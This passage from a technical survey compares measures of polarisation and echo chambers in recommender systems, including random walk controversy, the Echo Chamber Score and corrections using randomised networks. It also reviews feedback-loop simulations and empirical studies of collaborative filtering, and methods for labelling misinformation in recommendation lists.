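Applying this to the running example requires links between users, so suppose that two users are linked if they share at least one item. That gives eight links, of which only u1–u5 and u3–u5 cross between the groups. If one user is marked on each side, the second group's is u5. In the first group u1 and u3 tie, and this example uses u1. Walks that start in the second group always end at u5, because u4 and u6 have no links outside the group. Walks that start in the first group end at u1 80% of the time and at u5 20% of the time. So every walk that ends at u1 started in the first group, and a walk that ends at u5 started in the second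 group with probability 1/1.2, or 0.83. The score is 1 × 0.83 − 0.17 × 0 = 0.83.

If a link requires two shared items, both crossing links disappear and the score rises to 1. Garimella and colleagues similarly required at least two retweets between a pair of users, because networks built from single retweets had given unreliable results.

In a test on 20 Twitter hashtags, half of them controversial, random walk controversy distinguished the controversial hashtags from the rest better than four other measures did. It did less well on some networks from earlier research. A karate club of 34 members, which the earlier research had classed as controversial, scored only 0.11, perhaps because the network is too small for random walks. A network of Facebook users at a Brazilian university, classed as not controversial, scored higher, at 0.35.

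### The Echo Chamber Score and its successor

Random walk controversy assumes two sides. Alatawi, Sheth and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect*, wanted a measure that would work with any number of communities and without labels for people's ideology. They trained a neural network on retweets and the text of users' posts, so that each user becomes a point in a learned space and similar users lie close together. For each user, λ is the average distance to the other members of their community, and Δ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other community. The user's score is

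(max(Δ, λ) + Δ − λ) / (2 · max(Δ, λ))

The Echo Chamber Score averages this over the users in each community, then over the communities. It runs from 0 to 1, but 0.5 is neutral, meaning a user is as far from their own community as from the nearest other one.

The running example has no learned space, so 1 minus the Jaccard similarity can serve as the distance. For u1, λ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.93, which gives a score of 0.73. The score for the whole example is 0.71.

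Alatawi and colleagues compared their score with the random walk controversy score, using retweets about two political arguments and two events, the Super Bowl and the SXSW festival.

| Topic | Echo Chamber Score | Random walk controversy | Users in each community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.714 | 0.419 | 3,984; 2,582 |
| Abortion | 0.626 | 0.512 | 3,933; 1,154 |
| Super Bowl | 0.485 | 0.273 | 5,398; 39; 23 |
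| SXSW | 0.465 | 0.483 | 1,532; 717; 85; 54; 34; 14 |

A music and technology festival scored as more divided on random walk controversy than the argument over guns after a school shooting. The team attributes this to the forced split of users into two sides. That may be right, but they also used different algorithms to find the groups for the two measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

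The Echo Chamber Score gives every community equal weight, whatever its size. In the Super Bowl data, two communities with a total of 62 users determine two thirds of the score, and the other 5,398 users determine the rest. A few tiny, tight-knit groups could therefore make a largely undivided network look like a set of echo chambers.

The scores also depend on the text of people's posts. When the team left it out and used only retweets, the scores for guns and abortion fell to 0.571 and 0.550, and most of the difference between them disappeared.

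A successor, *Transformer-Based Quantification of the Echo Chamber Effect in Online Communities* (Ghafouri, Alatawi and colleagues, 2024), uses only text once it has found the communities. It converts 200 recent tweets from each user into lists of 768 numbers with a pretrained language model, averages the lists for each user, and calculates two scores. "Echo" is 1 divided by the variance of these averages within a community, so it is higher when members write alike and has no upper limit. "Polarisation" is the accuracy with which a simple classifier can tell which of two communities a user belongs to, where guessing would achieve 50% and perfect separation 100%.

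The classifier reached 92% for guns, 89% for abortion and 86% for the war in Ukraine, but also 82% for the two largest SXSW communities, which had no political affiliation. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, users may be separable by dialect, location or daily concerns, and the score does not show which. A recommender that grouped people by language or city would therefore produce high polarisation on this measure, even without dividing them by opinion.

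### Distance between connected users

If researchers know people's opinions, they can measure how far apart connected users are, as the polarisation index of Wang, Liu and colleagues does. A similar measure, the disagreement energy, adds up the squared differences over all links:

E = Σ (x(u) − x(v))², summed over linked users u and v

The energy has a minimum of 0 and no fixed maximum, because it grows with the number of links. If u1, u2 and u3 hold the opinion −1 and the other three users hold +1, each link between users with opposite opinions adds 4. When one shared item is enough to link two users, there are two such links, so the energy is 8. When a link requires two shared items, there are none, and the energy, like that index, is 0. Random walk controversy instead rises from 0.83 to 1. A recommender that completely separated the two groups would therefore look successful if judged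 by energy and very harmful if judged by random walk controversy.

In *Whose Polarization Is It?*, Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026) object that this measure conflates conflict with diversity. They propose a variant that also includes pairs of users who are not directly linked. It weights each difference in opinion by the chance that a three-step random walk leads from one user to the other. But no walk connects two completely isolated camps, so the variant is also 0 if everyone within each camp agrees.

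A correlation avoids that problem. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) correlate each user's opinion with the average opinion of the people that user follows. Their neighbour correlation index runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that everyone follows people who think as they do. The index doesn't measure the size of the disagreement, so two isolated camps score 1 whether their opinions are 0 and 1 or 0.49 and 0.51.

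Cinus and colleagues used this index and random walk controversy to study people recommenders, which suggest accounts to follow. They simulated networks of 400 users and about 5,500 links. Users accepted some recommendations, dropped an existing link at random for each new one, and adjusted their opinions after interacting with others. The team varied the starting network's homophily, here the chance that a user shares the opinion of their community, and its modularity, the degree to which links stay inside communities. They compared each outcome with a simulation without a recommender.

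The table gives the changes due to personalised PageRank, a recommender that favours accounts that a random walk from the user often reaches. Each cell has two figures, one from each of two models of how people change their minds.

| Starting network | Change in neighbour correlation | Change in random walk controversy |
|---|---|---|
| Low homophily, low modularity | −0.04, −0.03 | +0.13, +0.13 |
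| Low homophily, high modularity | −0.04, −0.02 | +0.03, +0.02 |
| High homophily, low modularity | +0.02, +0.08 | +0.13, +0.13 |
| High homophily, high modularity | −0.01, 0.00 | +0.03, +0.02 |

In the first row, a researcher who used only neighbour correlation would conclude that the recommender slightly weakened echo chambers, while one who used only random walk controversy would conclude that it increased polarisation. The likely reason is that neighbour correlation depends only on the accounts a user follows directly, whereas random walks cover longer paths. Cinus and colleagues suggest that personalised PageRank recommends people who are several steps away but still in the same community, which separates the communities further without making immediate neighbours more alike.

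A recommender based on shared connections, which is more similar to user-based nearest neighbours, mostly lowered random walk controversy slightly. The results are a reason not to rely on one measure, but they do not show how collaborative filtering affects news readers, because these systems recommend people rather than items.

### Choices that drive the score

Researchers must assign users to groups before calculating most of these scores. The running example shows how much one assignment can affect a score, and that the effect is larger for some measures than for others.

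| Measure | u5 with u4 and u6 | u5 with u1, u2 and u3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Jaccard similarity | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Echo Chamber Score | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Random walk controversy | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Random walk controversy hardly changes because u5 is the best-connected user in either group, and most walks end there. The Echo Chamber Score changes little overall, but u5's own score falls from 0.63 to 0.38, below the neutral point of 0.5, which correctly indicates that u5 is closer to the other group.

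In large networks, an algorithm usually finds the groups. Garimella and colleagues use one called METIS. *Retrospective Analysis of Controversial Subtopics on COVID-19 in Japan* (2021) notes that METIS produces two clusters of almost equal size. This suits an argument with two large sides, but not a search for a small cluster of people who share false stories. If a network of 10,000 people contains 300 who share them, an even split must group those 300 with thousands of others, and the score will mostly measure the separation between the two halves rather than between the 300 and everyone else.

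The number of groups also matters. For one set of retweets about gun control, an earlier team had sorted users by hand into gun-rights advocates, gun-control supporters and moderates. The two-way split put the moderates with the gun-control supporters. That may be a reasonable simplification, but we cannot tell from the resulting score whether the moderates linked the other two groups.

Researchers also have to choose which network to measure, such as a follow network, which records whom people chose to hear from, or a retweet network, which records what they passed on. Garimella and colleagues found that both could distinguish controversial topics from others. They also tried connecting people who used the same hashtags or shared links to the same pages or sites, but abandoned those networks because they were sparse and the two sides overlapped heavily, even on very controversial topics.

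That negative result matters for collaborative filtering because the interaction graph is also built from shared items. People who look deeply divided by whom they retweet may look much less divided by what they read, and the algorithm uses records of what they read. None of these networks include data on what a recommender showed to users. To attribute separation to the recommender, researchers would have to link users to the items it recommended and compare that graph with a graph of the users' own earlier choices or of a baseline's recommendations.

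Some measures need labels for people's viewpoints. These are known in a simulation, but on a real platform researchers have to infer them. Alatawi and colleagues inferred them from the political leanings of the news sites that people linked to, and could label 1,022 of the 6,566 users in the gun data and 200 of the 2,436 in the SXSW data. The people who post the most political links may not be typical of other users.

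Another way is to use only the network. *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2017) scores each user by how quickly random walks from that user reach prominent people on each side, and each article by the average score of the users who shared it. This works in any language, but it would count a storm warning as partisan if the warning happened to circulate on one side.

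### Comparison with randomised graphs

An algorithm that searches for the best split of users into groups will find one even in random data. The six users of the running example can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The best of these splits has a gap in Jaccard similarity of 0.41, but the average gap over all ten is exactly 0. A network of thousands of users has far more possible splits, so chance alone can produce two groups that look well separated.

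In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested whether eight measures of structural polarisation, including random walk controversy, give high scores to random networks. They shuffled the links in 203 Twitter networks, which had on average about 4,000 users and three links per user. They shuffled the links in several ways, looked for two groups again in each shuffled network, and recalculated the scores. All eight measures gave high scores to random networks that resembled typical real ones in density and in how unevenly links were distributed.

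Very well-connected users can trap random walks on the side where they started, even when a network has no real sides. A network about a British election debate had a random walk controversy of 0.57. When the team shuffled its links but left each user with the same number of them, the average was still 0.27. A network around the Finnish hashtag #translaw scored 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74.

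The correction that Salloum and colleagues propose is to subtract what chance would produce:

corrected score = observed score − average score of the shuffled networks

They shuffled each network 500 times, keeping every user's number of links the same. The election debate then scores 0.30 and #translaw −0.06, which reverses their order. A second version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores.

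To test whether the correction helps, a researcher read samples of tweets and labelled each network as polarised or not, except for 20 that already had labels. The team then checked how well each measure predicted the labels, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before correction, the measures scored between 0.20 and 0.53, with random walk controversy at 0.34. Correction raised these scores by 38% to 220%, and most measures then did better than the best uncorrected one. Two of the simplest measures, which just compare the number of links within and between groups, were among the best. The labels were partly a matter of judgement, and all the networks came from Twitter, but the improvement across all eight measures is good evidence that the correction helps.

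Density matters particularly for before-and-after comparisons. Salloum and colleagues point out that an intervention that makes people more active could lower random walk controversy just by adding links. A new recommender that led people to read and share more might therefore appear to reduce division when it had only made the network denser.

For an interaction graph, the natural shuffle keeps the number of items each user chose and the number of users who chose each item. This removes similarity that arises only because many people picked the same popular stories. But the test shows only whether the separation exceeds chance, not whether a recommender caused it, because a shared interest such as football would also separate users on a site without one.

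Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, argue that subtracting the average score of shuffled networks doesn't address the cause of the bias. The corrected score also depends on what the shuffle preserves, and it is unclear whether to keep the original groups or find new ones. They trace part of the bias in random walk controversy to walks that start at a marked user, which end immediately on their own side. Excluding those starts lowers the score of the running example from 0.83 to 0.77 and removed the bias in their random networks.

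The paper's own measure, DSP, doesn't use marked users. It calculates how much of the information reaching each person would come from each group. It counts exposure to one's own group as positive and to the other as negative, and weights each group's contribution by the size of the other group. If 90 red and 10 blue users are all connected to each other, a red user hears from 89 other reds and 10 blues. This looks like an echo chamber but only reflects the group sizes. The weights are 10/99 for red and 89/99 for blue, so the two contributions cancel and the score is 0.

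DSP also has an expected score of 0 when links and group labels are both random and independent of each other. This is not guaranteed when an algorithm finds the groups by searching the same links, because the labels then depend on the links. Preti and colleagues remove a bias in the scoring, but researchers who find groups this way still need to check whether a random network would produce equally convincing ones.

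Group size remains a problem. Stępień and colleagues audited seven families of polarisation measures, including the disagreement energy but not random walk controversy or the Echo Chamber Score. None passed all the checks that applied to it, and small groups systematically scored as more polarised than otherwise equivalent large ones. In one experiment, they kept a minority of 100 users the same and varied only the size and links of the surrounding majority. These changes altered the minority's scores when users influenced each other's opinions, but not when opinions were fixed.

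Salloum and colleagues found that all eight of their measures, including random walk controversy, depended on the balance between group sizes under at least some conditions. A small community that shares false stories might therefore look like an unusually strong echo chamber partly because it is small. Comparing it with communities of the same size that formed around accurate stories would be a fairer test.

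## Testing whether repeated recommendations narrow and divide users

Much of the worry about collaborative filtering concerns repeated recommendations, but a single list or graph describes only one moment. People act on recommendations, the system learns from what they did, and its next recommendations may be narrower. To test this feedback loop, a researcher has to follow the same users over many rounds and compare the results with what would have happened under a simpler recommender. Nobody can observe both histories for one person, so most tests are simulations, and every simulation needs a rule for how people respond to recommendations.

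### The steps of a feedback-loop test

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, present a software package for simulating recommenders. Its rounds follow a sequence that most such tests share:

1. Train the recommender on the existing records and predict what each user will like.
2. Recommend a few items to each user.
3. Decide which of them each user takes, according to an assumed rule.
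4. Add those choices to the records and retrain.
5. Measure the lists and the users, then start the next round.

A second run starts from the same users and records but uses a baseline recommender, such as one that picks random items or the most popular ones. The effect of personalisation is the difference between the two runs.

In one round of the running example, each of the six users receives and accepts one new item, with ties broken alphabetically. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between users.

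| | Within groups | Across groups | Gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| After user-based recommendation | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| After most-popular recommendation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

User-based recommendation nearly doubles the gap between the groups, while most-popular recommendation halves it. Both roughly double the average similarity over all pairs of users, so reporting only that average would hide whether the gap grew or shrank.

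The gap also depends on the number of rounds. If user-based recommendation continues, the first group runs out of its own items and starts to receive the second group's. The gap falls to 0.75 after two rounds, 0.50 after three, 0.25 after four and 0 after five, when everyone has all eight items. This is an artefact of a tiny catalogue in which nobody chooses an item twice, but anyone designing a simulation has to decide whether users can repeat items and whether new ones arrive.

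The rule for how users choose matters at least as much. If the six users ignored every recommendation, the gap would stay at 0.41 under any algorithm.

### When a recommender is polarising

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that much can depend on that rule. In their model, people own books that are either red or blue, and the recommender has no information about the colours. They call a recommender polarising for someone who owns mostly red books if the probability that a recommended book is red, given that the person accepts it, is greater than the share of their current books that are red. The same definition applies to someone who owns mostly blue books, with the colours swapped.

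An unbiased user accepts red and blue books equally often. A biased user accepts a book of either color with a probability equal to that color's share of their collection. For example, a biased user whose collection is 70% red accepts 70% of the red books offered and 30% of the blue ones.

The team analysed three simple algorithms, all based on random walks between users and the books they own:

- SimpleSALSA takes three random steps from the user, to one of their books, to another owner of that book, and to one of that owner's books, which it recommends.
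- SimpleICF, a simplified form of item-based collaborative filtering, picks one of the user's books at random. It then takes many two-step walks from that book and recommends the book where most of them end.
- SimplePPR takes many three-step walks from the user and recommends the book where most of them end.

The proofs assume equal numbers of red and blue books, and let the numbers of users and books grow without limit. The users' red shares must vary and be spread symmetrically around one half. Everyone owns about the same number of books, and a user's chance of owning a given red book is proportional to their red share. Under these conditions, two books of the same colour have more owners in common than two of different colours.

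Dandekar and colleagues prove that SimplePPR is polarising even for unbiased users, whereas SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF are polarising only for biased ones. Their formulas give the following probabilities that an accepted book is red, for a user whose books are 70% red in a population where users' shares of red books are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Algorithm | Unbiased user | Biased user |
|---|---|---|
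| SimpleSALSA | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| SimpleICF | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| SimplePPR | 1 | 1 |

SimpleSALSA makes an unbiased user's collection more balanced, because the walk passes through another owner, whose tastes affect the recommendation. SimpleICF leaves the balance unchanged. SimplePPR always recommends a red book, because a walk is slightly more likely to end at each red book, and the algorithm picks the book where walks end most often.

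The result for SimpleICF does not apply to all item-based collaborative filtering. SimpleICF starts from one random item in the user's history, whereas the usual item-based formula adds up an item's similarities to everything in that history. In the book model, once a user owns more red books than blue, every red book has a higher total than any blue book. A system that recommended only the highest-scoring book would then always recommend red, as SimplePPR does. The outcome depends on whether the algorithm samples from the user's tastes or always follows the strongest one.

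Dandekar and colleagues also studied how opinions change among friends, without a recommender. Each person has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and s is the average opinion of their friends. If people put no separate weight on their current opinion, the next one is

x(new) = xᵇ · s / (xᵇ · s + (1 − x)ᵇ · (1 − s))

The parameter b measures how strongly people favour evidence that agrees with them. Suppose two equal camps start at 0.7 and 0.3, and everyone has three times as many friends in their own camp as in the other. For the first camp, s is 0.6. Its members move towards the other camp, to 0.6, if b = 0, but away from it, to 0.78, if b = 1.

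With this mix of friends, the camps end at opposite extremes if b is at least 1, settle into a lasting disagreement if b is between 0.5 and 1, and agree in the middle if b is below 0.5. The team also proves that when people simply average their friends' opinions, total disagreement between friends never rises, however like-minded the friends are. So in this model, having like-minded friends polarises people only if they also weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe.

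### Weights on similarity and popularity

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, analysed a version of user-based nearest neighbours with two adjustable weights. When it is user u's turn, the probability of clicking on item i is

P(u, i) = Σ [w(u, v)^α / Σ w(u, z)^α] · [r(v, i)^β / Σ r(v, j)^β]

The outer sum runs over all users v, including u. The sums in the denominators run over all users z and all items j. w(u, v) is the cosine similarity between two users' click counts, and r(v, i) is the number of times v has clicked on i. Raising α gives more weight to the most similar users, and raising β gives more weight to the items each of them has clicked on most.

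Repeated clicking leads to one of three outcomes:

| Weights | Outcome | What users end up clicking |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Disorder | All items equally often |
| β above 1, α below 1 | Consensus | The same single item for everyone |
| β above 1, α above 1 | Polarisation | A single item each, which differs between groups |

The boundary at β = 1 is easiest to see for a user whose clicks depend only on their own history. If 60% of their clicks have gone to one item and 40% to another, the next click goes to the first item with probability 0.6 when β is 1, so the shares tend to stay where they are. With β = 2 the probability is 0.69, and the first item's share grows. With β = 0.5 it is 0.55, and the shares move towards equality.

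Consensus is still possible when both weights are above 1, but it is very unlikely in a large system. If α is so high that users do not affect each other, the chance that all N users settle on the same item out of M is M^(1 − N). For five users and ten items, that is one in 10,000.

Standard user-based collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, which lies on the boundary. Bellina and colleagues regard the boundary as best because users there receive personalised recommendations without getting stuck on one item. However, their simulated users pick items with probabilities proportional to the scores. Many services show only the highest-scoring items, which favours those items more strongly, so a real user-based recommender may not be on the boundary.

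The simulated users also have no tastes of their own. They all start with identical records, and the system amplifies the differences created by their first random clicks. The model therefore shows that collaborative filtering can divide identical users, but not how much it adds to existing divisions.

This limits what the team's comparison with real data can establish. They took listening records from the music site last.fm for samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users and the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting values of α were between 1.74 and 1.98. The model reproduced the wide spread of play counts and of similarities between users, though it did not fully match that of artists' popularity. Bellina and colleagues take the fit as a sign that a collaborative filtering algorithm is at work on the site. But people who love a few artists and ignore the rest would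 produce very uneven play counts even without a recommender.

### Preference drift in matrix factorisation

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) simulates a user whose tastes change. The recommender uses a form of matrix factorisation that keeps the item features fixed and repeatedly updates the user's features. It predicts that a user with features u will like an item with features x with probability σ(s), where s = u · x is the item's score and the logistic function σ turns any score into a probability. It usually recommends high-scoring items but sometimes tries others.

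The user's true probability of liking the item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

π(x) = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The factor a(s), the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constant γ measures how easily the user's tastes shift. Because r(s) has the same sign as s, users like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts and items with negative scores slightly less. With γ = 0.5, an item with a score of 1 has a predicted probability of 0.73 and a true probability of 0.85. For a score of −1, the predicted probability is 0.27 and the true probability is 0.15.

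The system then corrects its error by making the scores more extreme, and the user's tastes drift with them. If the item features vary in every dimension, the expected update is zero only when the user's feature vector is zero, meaning that the system attributes no preferences to the user. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this state is unstable, because from any other starting point the vector grows longer in every round.

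In these equations, the result depends entirely on the drift. If γ is 0, the system's predictions are correct and the expected update is zero wherever the user starts. If people grew tired of what they kept seeing, the drift would have the opposite sign and small updates would shrink the feature vector. The proof therefore covers matrix factorisation combined with users whose tastes harden, but it doesn't establish whether real tastes do.

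In simulations, users' probability of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1, both with invented items and with item features learned from film and song ratings. The team also added a small class of items representing problematic content and simulated users with some initial interest in it. The problematic items' share of recommendations kept growing even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled them contributed to this growth, because when users liked those items, the system became more likely to recommend the problematic ones.

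Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people who had been shown an average of over 25% borderline nudity among their videos during a week, and assigned about 37,000 of them to each of two groups. For one group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. That group saw fewer of these videos over time, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The increase suggests that the recommender had been showing these people more borderline nudity than was best even for engagement. The experiment tested a remedy for drift. Testing the drift itself would have required measuring whether earlier recommendations had increased people's liking for such videos.

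Users move in a similar way in other models. In *Is Polarization an Inevitable Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?*, Lee (2024) places users and content in a common space. In each round, every user receives the nearest 5% to 50% of the available content and moves part of the way towards its median. Users who start in a single cloud split into several clusters. Lee attributes the split to the geometry of similarity-based recommendation and leaves a full proof of convergence for later. But the recommender could not form clusters if users read the nearest items without moving.

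### Simulations with film ratings and shared baselines

In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix factorisation model on 94,157 real ratings by 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. In each round, the model recommended 100 new films to every simulated user, and the team added these films to the records and retrained the model. They described each film by its relevance to 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of films.

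Average diversity fell 7%, from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 among the recommended films by the tenth round. Noordeh and colleagues describe this as a decrease of seven standard deviations, but that figure measures how clearly the change stands out from the noise and is a poor guide to its size. They varied the numbers of users, films and rounds, and diversity fell every time. Ten rounds are also a long exposure, since a person who watched one film a night would need almost three years to get through the 1,000 recommendations.

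The simulated users accept every film and give it exactly the rating the system predicted, so each round of retraining adds only the model's own predictions to its data. The study also had no baseline recommender, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall is due to collaborative filtering. The first figure describes films that people had found in various ways, and a list of the most popular films might also have been less varied than those.

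Noordeh and colleagues then tried to get a single user out of the echo chamber by changing only that user's ratings. They gave high ratings to films far from the user's history, did the same for random films, and used two kinds of numerical optimisation to search for better ratings. None of these raised diversity much, and they conclude that a user cannot feasibly escape this way. Real users can also search for a film or ignore the recommendations.

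A simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt with their package, models users more realistically and has better baselines. Each simulated user has true tastes but can only roughly predict how much they will enjoy an item, and they pay more attention to items near the top of the list. Each round adds new items at random places in the lists. In each of 400 trials, the team used the same users and items to compare matrix factorisation and other recommenders with random recommendation and with an ideal recommender that has access to everyone's true tastes.

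The ideal recommender is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes would choose similar items even if the system served them perfectly. The researchers paired each user with the one whom the system considered most similar, measured the overlap of their choices, and subtracted the overlap under ideal recommendation. Recommenders that trained once, after 50 rounds, raised the overlap only slightly above the ideal level. Recommenders that retrained in every round raised it much more, while random recommendation kept it close to the ideal level. Retraining therefore contributed to the increase in overlap even though the users' tastes did not change.

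The results of such simulations are hard to combine into one estimate. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and opinion change, and found little consistency in their metrics. Each study of filter bubbles defined the term differently.

### Evidence from shoppers and news readers

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for the loop in records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. They started with five months of activity by 86,192 users in 2019 and discarded the first two months. They then compared 6,183 "followers", who clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they viewed, with 6,979 "ignorers", who did so in at most 20%. Each analysis included only users with enough activity.

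Followers' recommendations narrowed by only 0.6% over the period, with the average distance between recommended items falling from 1.0945 to 1.0882. For ignorers, the average distance fell from 1.0992 to 1.0989, a change that chance could explain.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether users' interests became more firmly grouped. They sorted users into clusters by their initial clicks, then checked how well those clusters still fitted at the end. The Calinski–Harabasz index, which is higher when clusters fit better, fell by an average of 48.4 for followers and 51.0 for ignorers. The team interprets the smaller fall among followers as a sign that recommendations had reinforced their interests.

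The team's figures don't support that reading. The fall gets smaller as the number of clusters rises, and the team used more clusters for followers (19 to 29) than for ignorers (15 to 25). With 24 clusters for both, the index fell by 48.2 for followers and 45.7 for ignorers, so the followers' original clusters had dispersed slightly more.

Another of their measures, which holds up better, compares the users' clusters at the start and end on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical clusters. For clusters based on clicks, followers scored 0.099 and ignorers 0.077, and followers also scored higher when the number of clusters was the same. For clusters based on purchases, the averages were almost equal. The followers' browsing interests were somewhat more stable, although few of the original groupings lasted among either followers or ignorers.

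The larger problem is that users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations. Someone with steady interests is easier to predict, so they receive more suitable recommendations and click on more of them. Steady interests could therefore have led users to follow recommendations, rather than following recommendations making their interests steadier. Randomly assigning users to different recommenders would distinguish between the two explanations.

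Studies of news readers are more relevant to misinformation than studies of shoppers. In a regression analysis published in 2023, researchers used records from two western European news sites that recommend articles by collaborative filtering. They modelled how the variety of a reader's recommendations changed over time, controlling for other influences. The recommended topics became slightly less varied in the first weeks after a reader signed up, but the researchers found no evidence that political variety decreased.

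A small early drop is to be expected when a system starts with no information about a reader and then learns their interests. A self-reinforcing loop should keep narrowing the recommendations well after those first weeks.

### Becoming more alike and growing apart

Recommendation can also make users more alike overall, which is known as homogenisation. This can happen at the same time as division. In the first round of the running example, user-based recommendation raised similarity between groups from 0.04 to 0.10, and raised similarity within groups much more.

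Lucherini and colleagues found that the overlap between each user and a similar partner increased. This would happen if everyone converged on the same items, but also if the population split into tight groups. Telling these apart would require measuring the overlap between dissimilar users as well.

Ge and colleagues describe a study of a music service by Hosanagar and colleagues, which concluded that personalisation gave users more in common rather than fragmenting them, because it helped them widen their interests. Ge and colleagues also note that their own result on diversity is the opposite of what earlier research on film recommendations found. In that research, following the recommendations seemed to slow the narrowing of what people received. Ge and colleagues suggest that this is because film advertising concentrates on commercial releases, so a recommender can still add niche films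 to the list.

### Segregation before polarisation

A network may also divide before opinions do. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 people who each follow about 15 others and hold opinions between −1 and 1. Each person's opinion shifts towards the posts they see that are within 0.45 of it. People sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow someone whose recommended post is more agreeable to them.

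The team compared random recommendation with two strategies. One recommends recent posts by people who share many connections with the user, and the other recommends posts whose opinions are closest to the user's. Neither is collaborative filtering, though the first also relies on overlap between users.

To describe the order of events, Zhao and colleagues plot segregation, the tendency to follow people with similar opinions, against polarisation, the division of opinions in the whole population. Both run from 0 to 1, and the pathway index is the area under the resulting curve:

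I = ∫ segregation d(polarisation)

The index is 1 if the network segregates completely before opinions begin to polarise, 0 if opinions polarise completely before the network segregates, and 0.5 if the two rise at the same rate. The team counts values of at least 0.6 as cases where segregation came first.

Even with random recommendations, either opinions or the follow network can divide first. If people change their minds quickly, opinions form camps before the network has rearranged itself. If they change their minds slowly, they have time to replace the accounts they disagree with, and the network divides first. When people changed their minds and their connections at comparable rates, recommending posts by opinion pushed the simulations towards segregating the network first. In some cases where influence on opinions was much stronger than the tendency to reconnect, it pushed them towards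 dividing opinions first.

Segregation did not always lead to polarisation. When nobody could repost, simulations that segregated first almost always ended in consensus. With reposting, a substantial share of such simulations ended with two or more camps. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts keep opinions in circulation and create small local clusters that trap people who are slow to change their minds.

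This makes it harder to decide when to stop a feedback-loop test. A researcher who measured only whom people follow might report an echo chamber in a population that was moving towards agreement. Measuring only opinions at the same moment might reveal no problem, even though the network had already separated people who would later polarise.

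## Counting false items in recommendation lists

A feed can narrow, and a network can split, even when all the news involved is accurate, so researchers have to measure false items separately. To test whether a recommender over-recommends them, researchers label the items, count the false ones in each list, and compare the count with a reference. Their choices at each step can change the result. Two teams use the same name for measures whose signs have opposite meanings.

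### Labelling items as false

Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023) labeled items claim by claim in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*. They used news stories that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged real or fake, and health news stories rated from 0 to 5, counting those rated below 3 as misinformation.

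Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that already look doubtful, so a catalogue made only of checked stories contains a far higher share of false stories than an ordinary news feed. In the PolitiFact data, 322 of the 542 stories (59%) are false, compared with 28% in the health data. A recommender that picked PolitiFact stories at random would therefore fill more than half of each list with false ones, on average.

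Researchers can study a more ordinary mix of items by looking for fact-checked claims among everything people share. Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, merged four collections of fact-checks into a list of 59,525 false claims and searched for them in the timelines of Twitter users. They treated all tweets with the same information as one item. Any item that matched no claim on the list counted as neutral, even if it made a false claim that nobody had checked. Text matching could also label true items as false. The team treated two texts as the same claim if a language model scored their similarity above 0.9, and "bleach does not cure COVID-19" has nearly the same words as "bleach cures COVID-19".

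Labelling by source lets researchers cover millions of posts, but it misses posts that don't link to a rated site and false claims in reputable newspapers. Some researchers label accounts instead. In *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues used tweets from 275 accounts classed as spreading disinformation and 275 legitimate journalism accounts. Account labels cover posts without links, but they miss false claims that journalists repeat.

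A third approach is to train a classifier on items that people have labelled by hand. Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024), in *Misinformation in video recommendations*, did this for 15,070 YouTube videos on subjects such as vaccines and the moon landing. Their classifier used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to decide whether the video promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked one or was neutral. It labelled 83% of the videos and was right about 83% of the time in testing.

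The classifier's accuracy may be too low for such a rare category. Only 1.3% of the videos, or about 196, are labelled as promoting misinformation, while 96% are labelled neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the neutral videos as promoting, about 145 of those 196 videos would actually be neutral.

### Misinformation count and misinformation ratio difference

Fernández and colleagues proposed three metrics for labelled items. The misinformation count is the false share of a user's list, averaged over all users:

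MC = average over users of (false items in the list / N)

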